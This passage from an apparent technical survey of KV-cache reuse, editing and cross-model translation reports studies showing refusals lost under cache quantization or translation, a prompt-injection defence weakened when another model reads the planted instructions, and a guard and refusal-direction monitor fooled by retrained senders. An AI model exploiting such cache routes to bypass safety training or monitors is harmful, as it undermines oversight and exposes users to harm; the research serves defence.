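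The HotpotQA losses seem to conflict with the finding that capabilities stay mostly in the weights, but the tasks may explain the difference. A model reads a long document during prefill, so reading skill should show up in the cache, while skill at writing a particular format is needed during decode. How much the models differ probably matters too. Loos and Eberle cite a 2026 study by Rajput in which ordinary LoRA adapters for question answering and maths lost only a few points when using the base model's cache.

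*DroidSpeak* also leaves a safety gap, because it picks the sensitive layers by task score and does not measure refusals or sycophancy. A layer that barely affects question answering might still carry one of those behaviours, and the system would reuse that layer's cache.

### Which layers carry a persona

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at layers in more detail in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt describing a terse emergency nurse, and replaced parts of its cache with those from the same model playing an anxious coding student. Both personas answered a single question about a dead sourdough starter.

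The researchers had copied the values in the replaced layers from the student's run, so those values closely resembled the student's whichever layers were chosen. The residual stream at layer 28, near the end of the model, was more informative. The table gives its shift toward the student persona, scaled to how much personas usually differ. It also gives the number of phrases typical of the student, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp", and the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls when the text becomes repetitive.

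| Layers replaced | Shift at layer 28 | Typical phrases per 100 words | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

All three replacements shifted the internal state by about the same amount, but the resulting text differed a lot. Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced no sign of the student. Replacing the middle layers produced text in the student's manner, with fairly varied wording, and replacing the late layers produced very repetitive text.

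The copied cache included entries for words the student had already generated, so it could have passed on those words as well as the persona. Sun and colleagues controlled for this by making both runs process identical tokens apart from the system prompt. Replacing the middle layers still shifted the state by 3.60 and gave 10.7 typical phrases per 100 words. Replacing all layers shifted it by 2.83 but gave only 3.3 phrases. But the middle layers' advantage in variety almost disappeared, at 0.60 against 0.57.

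The study is small, with one model, one pair of personas, and ten answers of at most 50 tokens per condition. Many of the student's typical phrases are hesitations, so garbled text can also score as the student. The results still show that an overseer who measures how closely an internal state resembles a known persona can get similar readings from models whose outputs look quite different.

### Steering a model by editing its cache

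The middle layers also mattered when Pustovit edited cached values to make models write more careful code. On Qwen3-8B, editing 12 middle layers raised the score exactly as much as editing all 36, while editing the last 13 raised it only from 0.60 to 0.67. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 1.47 without an edit, 2.27 after editing the middle layers and 2.47 after editing every layer. Editing the late layers had no effect on that model.

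Values tolerate such edits because they enter attention only as a weighted average. If $w_i$ is the weight on token $i$, $v_i$ its value, $\delta_i$ the change to that value and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit, then the layer's output is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(v_i + \alpha\,\delta_i) = \sum_i w_i v_i + \alpha \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

The first term is the original output, and the second is a shift whose size the editor can control. The attention weights come from queries and keys, so within that layer the model still attends to the same tokens as before.

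Editing a key changes the attention weights. Because the model rotates keys by position, a difference computed from keys at other positions has the wrong rotation for the position where it is added. The wrong tokens then get high attention scores, and the softmax amplifies the errors. When Pustovit edited the keys as well as the values, only 27% of outputs were coherent.

Editing values too strongly also damages the output. Qwen3-8B did best at an edit strength of 2, and at 3 only a fifth of its outputs were valid code. When the cache also held facts for the model to use, a strength of 2 cut accuracy from 72.5% to 40.5%, a drop that an accuracy check would detect.

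Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, do edit keys, but only at one position. They wrote pairs of prompts whose worked examples either showed the reasoning or gave just the answer. They then averaged the difference between the two caches at the last prompt token to get $S^k$ for keys and $S^v$ for values. For a new prompt, the software runs prefill as usual and changes that one token's entry in every layer:

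$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

The coefficients $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the edit. All the other tokens keep their original keys, which may be why the text stays coherent. The edit is made once and later tokens keep attending to it, whereas activation steering usually intervenes again at every new token. Accuracy changed modestly. Six small models gained 0.9 to 5 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, but the changes on GSM8K ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.8.

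A third method adds new entries to the cache without changing the existing ones. In *Memory Inception* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues run a short reminder, such as a description of a personality, through the model and keep the resulting keys and values in a separate bank. They store the keys before rotation, which avoids the problem with positions. During generation, selected attention heads in a few layers (5 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B) attend to the bank as well as the ordinary context.

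They compared the bank with putting the same guidance in the prompt. The score was the change in the intended trait on a personality questionnaire, minus the average change in the other traits. The bank scored higher than the prompt on Llama-3.1-8B (0.78 against 0.65) but lower on Qwen3 (0.27 against 0.36). Its advantage was clearer when the guidance changed mid-conversation. Qwen3's replies then matched the new style better with the bank than with a prompt (0.82 against 0.44), but a judge model rated their quality lower (7.75 against 8.54).

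The reminder never appears in the conversation, so someone reading only the transcript would see the model change its manner for no apparent reason. Unlike Pustovit's edited values, though, the bank comes from text, so an operator who records the reminder, the template around it and the chosen layers can rebuild and check the bank. The vectors that Belitsky and colleagues add also come from prompts, but from an average of many differences, so no single text corresponds to the edited entry.

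### Refusals lost when models share a cache

Refusal was one of the behaviours that depended on the cache in Loos and Eberle's experiments. Their adapters taught models to refuse harmless requests, but the effects of ordinary safety training, which teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, also seem to depend on the cache. Loos and Eberle report that Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *To Cache or Not to Cache* (October 2026), gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their base models, which had not had that training. Most of the models became more harmful. Reused values mattered more than reused keys, which fits the success of steering through values alone.

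The same operation can also make a model safer. In another 2026 study that Loos and Eberle describe, Zhao and colleagues gave misaligned fine-tuned models the base model's cache for everything before the user's message, which restored their alignment. The base model's cache weakens behaviours that depend on the fine-tuned model's own cache, whether those are harmful advice or refusals. Reusing base-model caches to save computation can therefore make a fine-tuned model either safer or less safe.

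### Refusals lost when software compresses a cache

Changes to a cache can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests when no second model is involved. Serving software often quantizes caches, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually check the result with perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured refusals directly in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the harmful requests that each model refused with a 16-bit cache and calculated the share it complied with at each level of quantization.

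No single cache precision was safe for every model. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity had risen noticeably. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B was already beginning to fail at 6 bits, but its perplexity rose more than a thousandfold at that precision, so an ordinary perplexity check would have revealed the problem.

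The problem also appeared in vLLM, a widely used serving program. The Qwen model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of vLLM's standard 8-bit formats and 7.1% with a more precise one. In simulation, it lost only 0.2% with an 8-bit format that has evenly spaced levels, so the number of bits is not enough to predict the loss.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between refusals and perplexity to where rounding errors fall. Perplexity reflects the whole internal state, but refusal depends on a few directions that may carry little of the state's total energy. Errors that are small relative to the whole state can therefore be large relative to its components along those directions.

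The rounding method can make this worse. The simplest method uses one grid of levels for all the channels in a layer, where a channel is one position in the key or value vector. The channel with the widest range sets the spacing. If its values span 100, the 16 levels of a 4-bit grid are about 6.7 apart. A channel whose values span only 5 covers less than one gap, so rounding leaves it with at most two different values. Most of that channel's information is lost, which matters if refusal depends on it.

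This suggests giving each channel its own grid. Xu and colleagues measure how much that would help with

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with a grid per channel}}{\text{refusals lost with one grid for all}}$$

A value near 1 means that wide channels were reducing the precision of the channels that refusal depends on, and finer grids should repair most of the damage. A value near 0 suggests that refusal depends on the wide channels themselves, so keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits is the better repair. If many layers are sensitive, the operator may need both repairs. Choosing the repair this way takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and the chosen repairs restored up to 97% of the lost refusals.

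An apparent fall in refusals can also come from how researchers count them. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied eviction, a form of compression that discards the cache entries for some tokens. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, keeping only the first four tokens and the last 30% of a long prompt's cache. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted by a filter for standard refusal phrases, but barely changed, from 99.0% to 99.5%, when counted by a trained classifier. The model was still declining to help, but in less standard words. A human annotator read the 56 answers where the two methods differed and agreed with the classifier on 53.

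Xu and colleagues used a trained classifier whose labels agreed well with human labels in a blind check, so changed wording is unlikely to explain their results. Chen and colleagues did find a real loss in one case, where the rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5% on a different set of harmful requests. A phrase filter takes little enough compute to run on every answer, but an operator who changes how the cache is stored should have a classifier or a person check its results.

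### What an evaluation on a model's own cache covers

Safety evaluations normally run a model on a cache it has just computed, often at full precision, so they don't show that the model is safe with another model's cache. If ten variants of a model share caches freely, there are 100 sender-receiver pairs, and evaluating each model separately covers only 10 of them. A pair isn't shown to be safe just because both models pass separately. In Lin and colleagues' test, the instruction-tuned model would have passed on its own cache, and the base model was never meant to answer users.

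An overseer therefore needs to test the combination that will run, with the same handover point and storage format. The handover point matters because a few template tokens can hold much of a behaviour. The test questions matter too. Tao and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how much the old cache changed the new model's predictions. On ordinary web text the average stayed between 3 and 4 at every length they tried, but on the record-lookup task it rose from 3 at 512 tokens to 31 at 32,000. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which passed caches directly between five pairs of related models, also recommends testing reuse on the questions the system will face.

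Comparing the caches themselves is a weaker check. At layer 37 of the updated DeepSeek model, Tao and colleagues found that swapping in the old cache for that layer alone changed the attention output by only 0.019 on their measure. The output changed by 0.473 when the layer instead received the input produced by earlier layers using old caches. An overseer who looked only at the late layers would see a small difference in the cache and miss the effect of the earlier ones. *KVShareArena* (2026) notes that the receiver also can't easily tell whether someone altered a cache before passing it on.

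Developers can avoid part of the problem by training models to share caches. *ICaRus*, a 2026 design, splits a model into a part that writes the cache and a part that generates text from it, and fine-tunes only the second part. Variants fine-tuned this way produce identical caches for the same text, so testing a variant on its own cache also covers the caches it gets from the others, provided the text and storage format match.

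## Caches translated from one model to another

A base model and its fine-tune can use each other's caches because they still compute keys and values in almost the same way. Separately trained models compute them differently. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) lists the obvious mismatches: the two models may differ in number of layers, number of heads and key length.

Even caches of the same shape are usually incompatible, because keys and values only work with the weights that use them. If someone multiplied every value in a cache by an invertible matrix and changed the next matrix in the model to undo the multiplication, the model would generate exactly the same text from different numbers. Separate training runs start from different random weights, and nothing makes them converge to the same numbers. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, plotted caches from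 Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and found them far apart, although the two models belong to the same family. They then trained a small network to translate the larger model's caches, and its output fell inside the region occupied by the smaller model's own caches. A fitted function of this kind is called a mapper.

### How a mapper works

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, built a mapper for switching between models of different sizes in one family. A service might start a conversation on a small model and move it to a large one when the questions get harder. The mapper spares the large model from running prefill on the whole conversation. It builds the receiver's cache in four steps:

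1. For each receiver layer, the software takes keys and values from the sender layers that best predict it. From Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, it uses eight layers.
2. It removes the position encoding from the sender's keys by undoing the rotation for each token's position.
3. It predicts the receiver's keys and values with a linear formula. Each head has one formula for keys and another for values.
4. It rotates the predicted keys by the receiver's own angles for those positions. Values have no position encoding, so they need only steps 1 and 3.

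For a key, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\hat{k} = (xW + b)\,R$$

where $x$ is a row containing the sender's unrotated keys for one token, $W$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers, and $R$ is the receiver's rotation at that position. In the Qwen3 pair, $x$ has 8 layers × 8 heads × 128 = 8,192 numbers, and the predicted key has 128.

To find $W$, Heo and colleagues ran both models on 500 web passages of 1,024 tokens and kept every fourth token, about 128,000 in all. They then used ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

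$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the sender's vector for one token, and the same row of $Y$ is the receiver's unrotated key for that token. Both $X$ and $Y$ have their averages subtracted. The chosen sender layers largely repeat each other, so the small term $\lambda I$ is needed to keep the solution stable. The calculation took 47 to 87 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. The resulting mappers have 1.0 to 3.4 billion parameters, as many as a small language model.

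When Heo and colleagues skipped the last step, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 78.1% to 25.8%, about the same as guessing. Leaving the keys rotated throughout made almost no difference on short prompts, but it makes the formula depend on the positions in the 1,024-token passages.

### How much accuracy the linear map keeps

The table gives the receiver's accuracy with a translated cache as a percentage of its accuracy with its own cache. The average covers five benchmarks, including the two shown.

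| Sender and receiver | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 68.8 |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2 | 69.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8 | 73.3 | 18.2 |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2 | 32.0 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6 | 32.7 | 1.6 |

Four pairs kept 73 to 98% of the receiver's accuracy. These averages overstate how well the pairs did, because four of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can score on them by guessing. After Heo and colleagues corrected for guessing, those four pairs kept 63 to 96%, and the other two kept 11 to 15%. On GSM8K, which requires a chain of correct steps, the 70-billion-parameter Llama kept less than a fifth of its accuracy. But translating a cache is much faster than prefill. For 32,000 tokens, the Qwen3 mapper from 14B to 32B took 0.28 seconds, while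 prefill took 7.0 seconds.

How closely the predicted keys matched the real ones was a poor guide to how well a pair would do. Over 12 tests, it had a correlation of −0.20 with the accuracy kept on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. How closely the attention output matched was a better guide, with a correlation of +0.57. The receiver uses a key only by multiplying it with queries, so an error in a direction that no query weights does no harm, while a smaller error in a direction that queries weight heavily can change the answer. When Heo and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a small neural network, the errors on the two failing Ministral pairs moved away from the heavily weighted directions, and the accuracy kept rose from 68% to 92% for one pair and from 59% to 96% for the other.

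Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, offer a simpler explanation for the 8B to 14B failure, which they attribute to the position step. When they reapplied the receiver's rotation, a linear mapper for this pair scored 68.4% on MMLU and 73.6% on GSM8K, compared with 72.2% and 88.0% for the receiver alone. The failure may therefore have been a software error, but that does not explain why the neural network did so well in Heo and colleagues' test, which they say was otherwise identical.

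Other mappers have a second stage of fitting. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes KV-Lingo, which starts from a least-squares fit and then adjusts the mapper until the receiver's predictions resemble those it makes with its own cache. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models whose linear-attention layers keep a fixed-size state.

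All of these methods aim to rebuild the cache that the receiver would have computed, so a perfect mapper would remove every trace of the sender. *BridgeKV* (2026) instead trains a mapper to carry the sender's influence. A large model processes the prompt, a small one answers, and training pushes the small model's predictions toward the large model's. A close match to the small model's usual behaviour would therefore be a sign that the mapper had failed.

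### Cache-to-Cache fusion

Fu and colleagues' own system, C2C, keeps the receiver's cache and adds a correction to it. Both models run prefill on the same input, and a trained network called a fuser computes the correction for each token from both models' keys and values. One part of the network scales the correction for each head, and a gate switches it on or off for each layer. The software pairs the two models' last layers and works backwards. If the tokenizers differ, it matches each receiver token to a sender token by converting the receiver token to text and encoding that text with the sender's tokenizer.

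Keeping the receiver's cache made a large difference. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender except in the last row.

| What the receiver generates from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own cache | 37.0 |
| The translated cache alone | 20.7 |
| Both caches, fused | 44.9 |
| Both caches, fused, with the gate | 48.0 |
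| Fusion with a second copy of itself, with the gate | 46.4 |

The receiver did worse with the translated cache alone than with no help. Most of the gain from fusion did not need a different model, since a second copy of the receiver gave 9.5 of the 11 points (last row). This fits the causal audits described earlier, where C2C's gains hardly depended on the content of the message.

### Carrying content the receiver has not seen

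C2C corrects the receiver's cache token by token, so both models must process the same text. This means it can't be used when the sender has information that the receiver lacks, which is when shared state would be most useful.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, first measured how much of a cache this case requires. They passed caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B, which has 288 key-value heads, and set some heads to zero. When the receiver could also see the question, 10 well-chosen heads gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for all 288. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy was still low with 150 heads.

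Chen and colleagues therefore translate the whole cache, using a separate small network for each of the receiver's key-value heads. They remove and restore the position encoding as in the linear map. They train the networks first to reproduce the receiver's cache, then to help the receiver generate correct answers. In tests between Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the receivers never saw the question, so they could only have learned the numbers in each problem from the translated cache. They solved 82 to 91% of GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, under the same condition, the new method scored 64 to 82%, while C2C scored at most 3%.

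Two other methods send a summary of the sender's cache. LCF-X, from Rossi and colleagues, compresses the whole cache into one set of keys and values and uses it to correct every position in the receiver's cache. Rossi and colleagues tested it by splitting the paragraphs for HotpotQA questions between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B. The receiver's answers scored 24.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when it had only its own half, 32.7 when the sender also wrote it a message, and 35.1 with LCF-X. With all the paragraphs, the receiver scored only 30.0, so part of the gain from LCF-X probably came from training the translator on this task.

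In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both models' caches to determine what the translator sends. They tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five tasks with divided evidence. Their method averaged 52.4, compared with 49.8 for a version of LCF-X and 48.9 for communicating in text. Text did better than their method on one task, QASC.

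### Why a similar key can be useless

All of this seems to conflict with *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026), in which Deng, Liu and Zhu argue that a foreign cache should never replace the receiver's own. They tested this with passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts. The sender processed the full passage, and the receiver processed a copy with the answer blanked out. The receiver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 18% of 200 questions from the blanked passage and 66.5% from the full one.

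Their argument rests on how attention uses keys. The softmax divides a fixed amount of weight among tokens, so small errors in the keys can change which token gets the most. If the right token scores 10 and another scores 8, the right token gets 88% of the weight that the two share. If errors in the keys change those scores to 8.5 and 9.5, it gets only 27%. Errors in values do less harm, which fits Pustovit's success in steering models by editing values alone. Activations enter before the softmax, and each layer rescales them and adds its update, so a small error stays small.

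To make replacement as likely as possible to work, Deng and colleagues used only keys that the receiver had produced itself. They collected 6,000 keys from other texts and replaced each true key with the most similar one. The substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the true keys, where 1 means the same direction. The receiver then answered none of the 200 questions correctly. It had answered 18% correctly with the blank, so the substitutes disrupted the rest of its processing as well as failing to deliver the fact. Six other models, from three families in all, answered at most 0.8% of questions correctly in the same test.

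The substitute key differs from the true key more than a cosine of 0.826 might suggest. The angle between them is 34 degrees, and if they have the same length, the part of the substitute perpendicular to the true key is 56% of that length.

Deng and colleagues also blended the true and substitute keys in different proportions and concluded that the receiver's score did not decline gradually. Their numbers do not clearly support this. With no substitute in the blend, the receiver should have scored 66.5%, but the reported score is 18%. The test seems to have started from a cache without the answer. If so, it cannot show how much error a cache with the answer would tolerate.

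Augmentation worked much better. With the sender's cache alongside its own, the receiver answered 55.5% of the questions correctly without any training. Adding a small adapter to the receiver's attention raised this to 69.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 66.5% it scored with the full passage. When the sender's passage was also blanked out, the receiver scored about 20%.

This comparison is uneven. In the augmentation test, the sender was the same model as the receiver, so its cache was exactly right, while in the replacement test, the keys came from other texts. When Deng and colleagues restored the receiver's exact keys, the receiver scored its usual 66.5%. When they used augmentation with roughly translated keys from GPT-Neo-1.3B, an unrelated model, the receiver scored at most 8%, no better than a control without the answer. The results show that keys have to be accurate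 in the right ways. They are weaker evidence that adding a cache works better than replacing the receiver's cache with one of equal quality. C2C's rise from 20.7% to 44.9% is better evidence for that.

### Replacing activations

Activations gave the opposite result. Deng and colleagues overwrote the receiver's residual vectors at the blanked words with the sender's, without training anything. On this version of the test, the receiver scored 20% with the blanked passage, 56.7% with the blanked passage and overwriting at layer 12, and 74.2% with the full passage. Adding a mixture of several senders' activations helped less than overwriting. On the 89 questions the receiver could answer from the full passage, overwriting gave the right answer 74% of the time and adding did so 44% of the time.

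That 74% is not comparable to the receiver's normal score of 74.2%, although Deng and colleagues treat the two as equal. The normal score covers all 120 questions, while on those 89 the receiver scores 100% by definition. Replacement recovered about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between the blanked and full passages. The researchers also specified the exact positions and layers to use, which working agents would not know. At layers 16 and 20, mismatched activations also raised accuracy to about 42%, so only the results from earlier layers are reliable.

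### What could explain the conflict

Heo and colleagues replaced every key and value in Qwen3-32B's cache, and the model kept 98% of its accuracy even though the replacement keys were not very accurate either. Their formula captured 79% of the variation in the receiver's keys, which implies a correlation of about 0.89. The size of the error is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The pattern of the error is a better candidate. A mapper predicts the key for the same token in the same text, while Deng and colleagues' substitutes came from different texts, and each was wrong in its own way. Suppose the same error $e$ affects every key that a query $q$ is compared with. Each score becomes

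$$q \cdot (k_i + e) = q \cdot k_i + q \cdot e$$

If a mapper adds the same error to every key, all of a query's attention scores change by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same weights as before. Errors that vary from token to token can change the ranking. Position rotations complicate this, and a mapper's errors are not all shared across tokens, but fitting the whole cache at once should make the errors more consistent than choosing each key separately.

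Whether a cache needs translating also depends on how the two models are related. Loos and Eberle needed no mapper between a base model and its fine-tunes, but Deng and colleagues had mixed results with related models. Their adapter, trained on the receiver's own caches, worked equally well with caches from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not with those from the code and maths versions, even though caches from all three versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to the receiver's. The test used four senders at once, only one of which had the answer, and without the adapter the receiver could not find the answer even when all four caches were its own. The failure may therefore have more to do with searching among several caches than with whether the receiver could use one of them.

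But lineage cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers have translated caches between model families. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) reports that receivers kept 95% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions when caches were translated among Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Chen and colleagues' method also worked for translating caches from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, though it did worse than sending text on tasks outside its training when the receiver could not see the question.

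The task explains some of the difference. A model can do well on a multiple-choice benchmark even with a damaged cache, whereas Deng and colleagues' test depends on one specific fact. But *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) also used SQuAD. Qwen3-14B scored 90.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers when it used a cache translated from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 86.9 when it used its own. It had no other access to the passage, so it must have got the specific facts from the translated cache. On MATH-500, the score for the same pair of models fell from 76.6% to 69.8%.

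The amount of fitting may explain much of the remaining difference in results. Deng and colleagues fitted their GPT-Neo translation on 40 examples, while Heo and colleagues used about 128,000 tokens and Chen and colleagues trained for 32,000 steps. But Deng and colleagues also tried replacement with high-capacity networks for each layer, and these reached only 20%, against a floor of 18%. Their failure is still unexplained, since similar networks succeeded elsewhere. Running one of the successful mappers on Deng and colleagues' blanked passages would be a direct test.

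### Whether safety training survives translation

Baser and colleagues tested whether a receiver still refuses harmful requests, which none of these accuracy tests measures. They used three pairs of models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3 families and four types of mapper, including Heo and colleagues' linear one and one from *CacheBridge* (2026), a system for serving several models together. For each pair, they fitted each mapper once on web text and once on chat conversations, which gave 24 combinations.

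Translation alone often weakened refusals. With plain harmful requests and an ordinary sender, the receiver complied significantly more often in 13 of the 24 combinations. In the worst case, Ministral's compliance rate rose from 25.0% to 49.6%. In seven of the 13, the receiver's rate was also significantly higher than the sender's own, so the sender's weaker refusals don't fully explain the increase. Llama became safer with four of its eight mappers, but only two of those improvements held up when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

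Loss of general ability does not explain the increase in compliance. Mappers that caused larger drops in the receiver's GSM8K accuracy did not increase compliance more, and if anything they increased it less. Xu and colleagues found something similar with compressed caches, where refusals could disappear while general measures barely changed.

The sender's own training mattered even more. Baser and colleagues replaced the sender with a public copy with its refusal training removed, and left the mapper and receiver unchanged. Compliance rose by 16 to 45 points in all 24 combinations. Qwen3-32B still scored 69.4% on MMLU, compared with 71.2% with the ordinary sender's cache, so a routine capability test would probably not have revealed the substitution.

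### A defence that depends on who processes the content

Agents often process web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and these can contain planted instructions. Meta-SecAlign-8B, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, is trained to ignore such instructions. When it processed the content itself, it followed 0.4% of the planted instructions in Baser and colleagues' main test.

They then had a smaller Llama model process the content and pass a translated cache to Meta-SecAlign-8B, as an assistant might do to save money. Meta-SecAlign-8B now followed 26 to 30% of the instructions with the four mappers fitted on web text, and 44% with one fitted on chats. With another chat-fitted mapper, it followed only 1.9%, largely because it often refused the whole request. On a second benchmark, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 7 and 20%.

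A control without a mapper shows that translation errors were not the main cause. In this control, the original Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks the special training, processed the content and passed its cache directly to Meta-SecAlign-8B. The defended model followed 31.9% of the instructions, close to the 34.7% that the undefended model followed on its own. Its MMLU score did not fall. The defence evidently acts mostly while the model processes the content, and here the undefended model had already processed it.

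This fits Loos and Eberle's finding that fine-tunes mostly lost their trained dispositions when they generated from the base model's cache. But the experiment was limited because Baser and colleagues had fitted the mappers to the undefended Llama's cache, so even a perfect translation would have left out the defence. A mapper fitted to Meta-SecAlign-8B's cache might preserve more of it. Baser and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, but their control does not show whether they are right, because it used the undefended model's cache unchanged.

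### A guard for translated caches

Baser and colleagues tried to repair the translated cache before the receiver used it. They began with a method from Lin and colleagues that shifts reused values toward the ones the receiver would have computed. With an ordinary sender, this removed much of the harm that translation caused. But with a sender that had lost its refusal training, Qwen3-32B still complied with 27 to 56% of harmful requests, compared with 18.8% on its own cache.

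They then built HandoffGuard, a small network that adds a correction to the keys and values of nearly every translated token. During training, the receiver first answers each prompt from its own cache. The guard then learns corrections that make the receiver reproduce the first 32 tokens of that answer from the translated cache. Half of the training steps use a sender without refusal training. The guard is trained to match the receiver's normal answers, not to make it refuse, so harmless requests should still get their usual replies. For long prompts, the guard takes 4 to 8% as long as the prefill it helps to avoid.

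The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each receiver complied with when the sender had no refusal training.

| Receiver | Own cache | Translated cache | Translated cache with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0 | 57.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8 | 60.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 |

The guard lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and hardly changed how often the receivers refused safe requests. But these tests used the same altered senders as the training, and Baser and colleagues make no claim about other senders. The guard also did not restore the defence against planted instructions. It reduced their success rate from 29.6% to 10.0%, but mainly because the receiver refused more of the inputs that contained them.

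Its main stated limit is an attacker who knows the guard's weights. Retraining the sender against a stricter version of the guard raised compliance to 73–88%. The researchers also measured how strongly the receiver's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The first altered senders weakened this signal, but with the retrained senders it looked normal even when the receiver complied, so a monitor relying on it would have missed the problem. Baser and colleagues conclude that operators must keep the guard's weights private and still verify where each cache came from.

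### Testing the pipeline

The 0.4% result for Meta-SecAlign-8B holds only when the model processes its own input. As with direct cache sharing, an overseer has to test the combination the service will use, including the mapper.

The mapper alone can change how often a model complies with harmful requests. With the same Llama sender and receiver, compliance ranged from 14.2% to 46.7% depending on the type of mapper and the text used to fit it. A guard trained with one mapper can also be less effective with another. On Qwen3-32B, the stricter version of the guard held compliance to 16.2% with the mapper it was trained on, but compliance was 33.8% with CacheBridge's mapper. Retraining the guard lowered that to 19.6%. A change of sender, mapper or mapper fitting data therefore calls for new safety tests, even if the model that answers has not changed.

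## Prefix caches shared between requests and users

A model needs no mapper to reuse its own cache, and serving software routinely does this with prefix caches. Reuse can save a lot of time. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on a laptop chip with a 3,774-token document. Prefill took 14.7 seconds, while one further step with the document's cache already in memory took 0.3 seconds.

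Sharing these caches between users is safe only if the software loads the same cache the model would have computed for the new request.

### How the software finds a match

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how one widely used serving program does this. The program divides each request into blocks of tokens, typically 16 per block, and computes a hash for each full block. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and a good hash function almost never gives two different inputs the same code. For block $i$, the program computes

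$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, t_i,\, e_i)$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the block before it, $t_i$ is the list of tokens in the block, and $e_i$ holds anything else that should keep blocks apart, such as the adapter's identifier or a code for an attached image. The hash serves as the block's lookup key, which has nothing to do with the keys in attention. Each hash includes the previous one, so a block matches only if all the text before it matches too.

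A new request then goes through four steps:

1. The program hashes the request's blocks in order and looks each one up, stopping at the first block it can't find.
2. It marks the matching blocks as in use so that nothing deletes them.
3. It runs prefill on the remaining tokens only.
4. It adds each newly filled block to the table for later requests.

Suppose a block holds four tokens and a 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier request. The program reuses two blocks, or 8 tokens, and computes the other 6. When memory runs out, the program deletes the blocks that have gone unused the longest, so an often used prefix can stay in memory indefinitely.

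### Why an exact prefix leaves the answer unchanged

Later text does not change a prefix's cache, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the new tokens continue the position numbering and can attend to the whole cached prefix, every later step uses the same keys and values as it would after a full prefill. In Zhang's test, reusing the cache and running a full prefill produced the same 24 tokens, and the raw scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02.

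The small difference comes from rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) explains that cached and uncached inference are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in a different order, and computers round after each addition. The rounding differences often don't affect the output, as in Pustovit's 700 identical outputs, but they can occasionally change which token scores highest.

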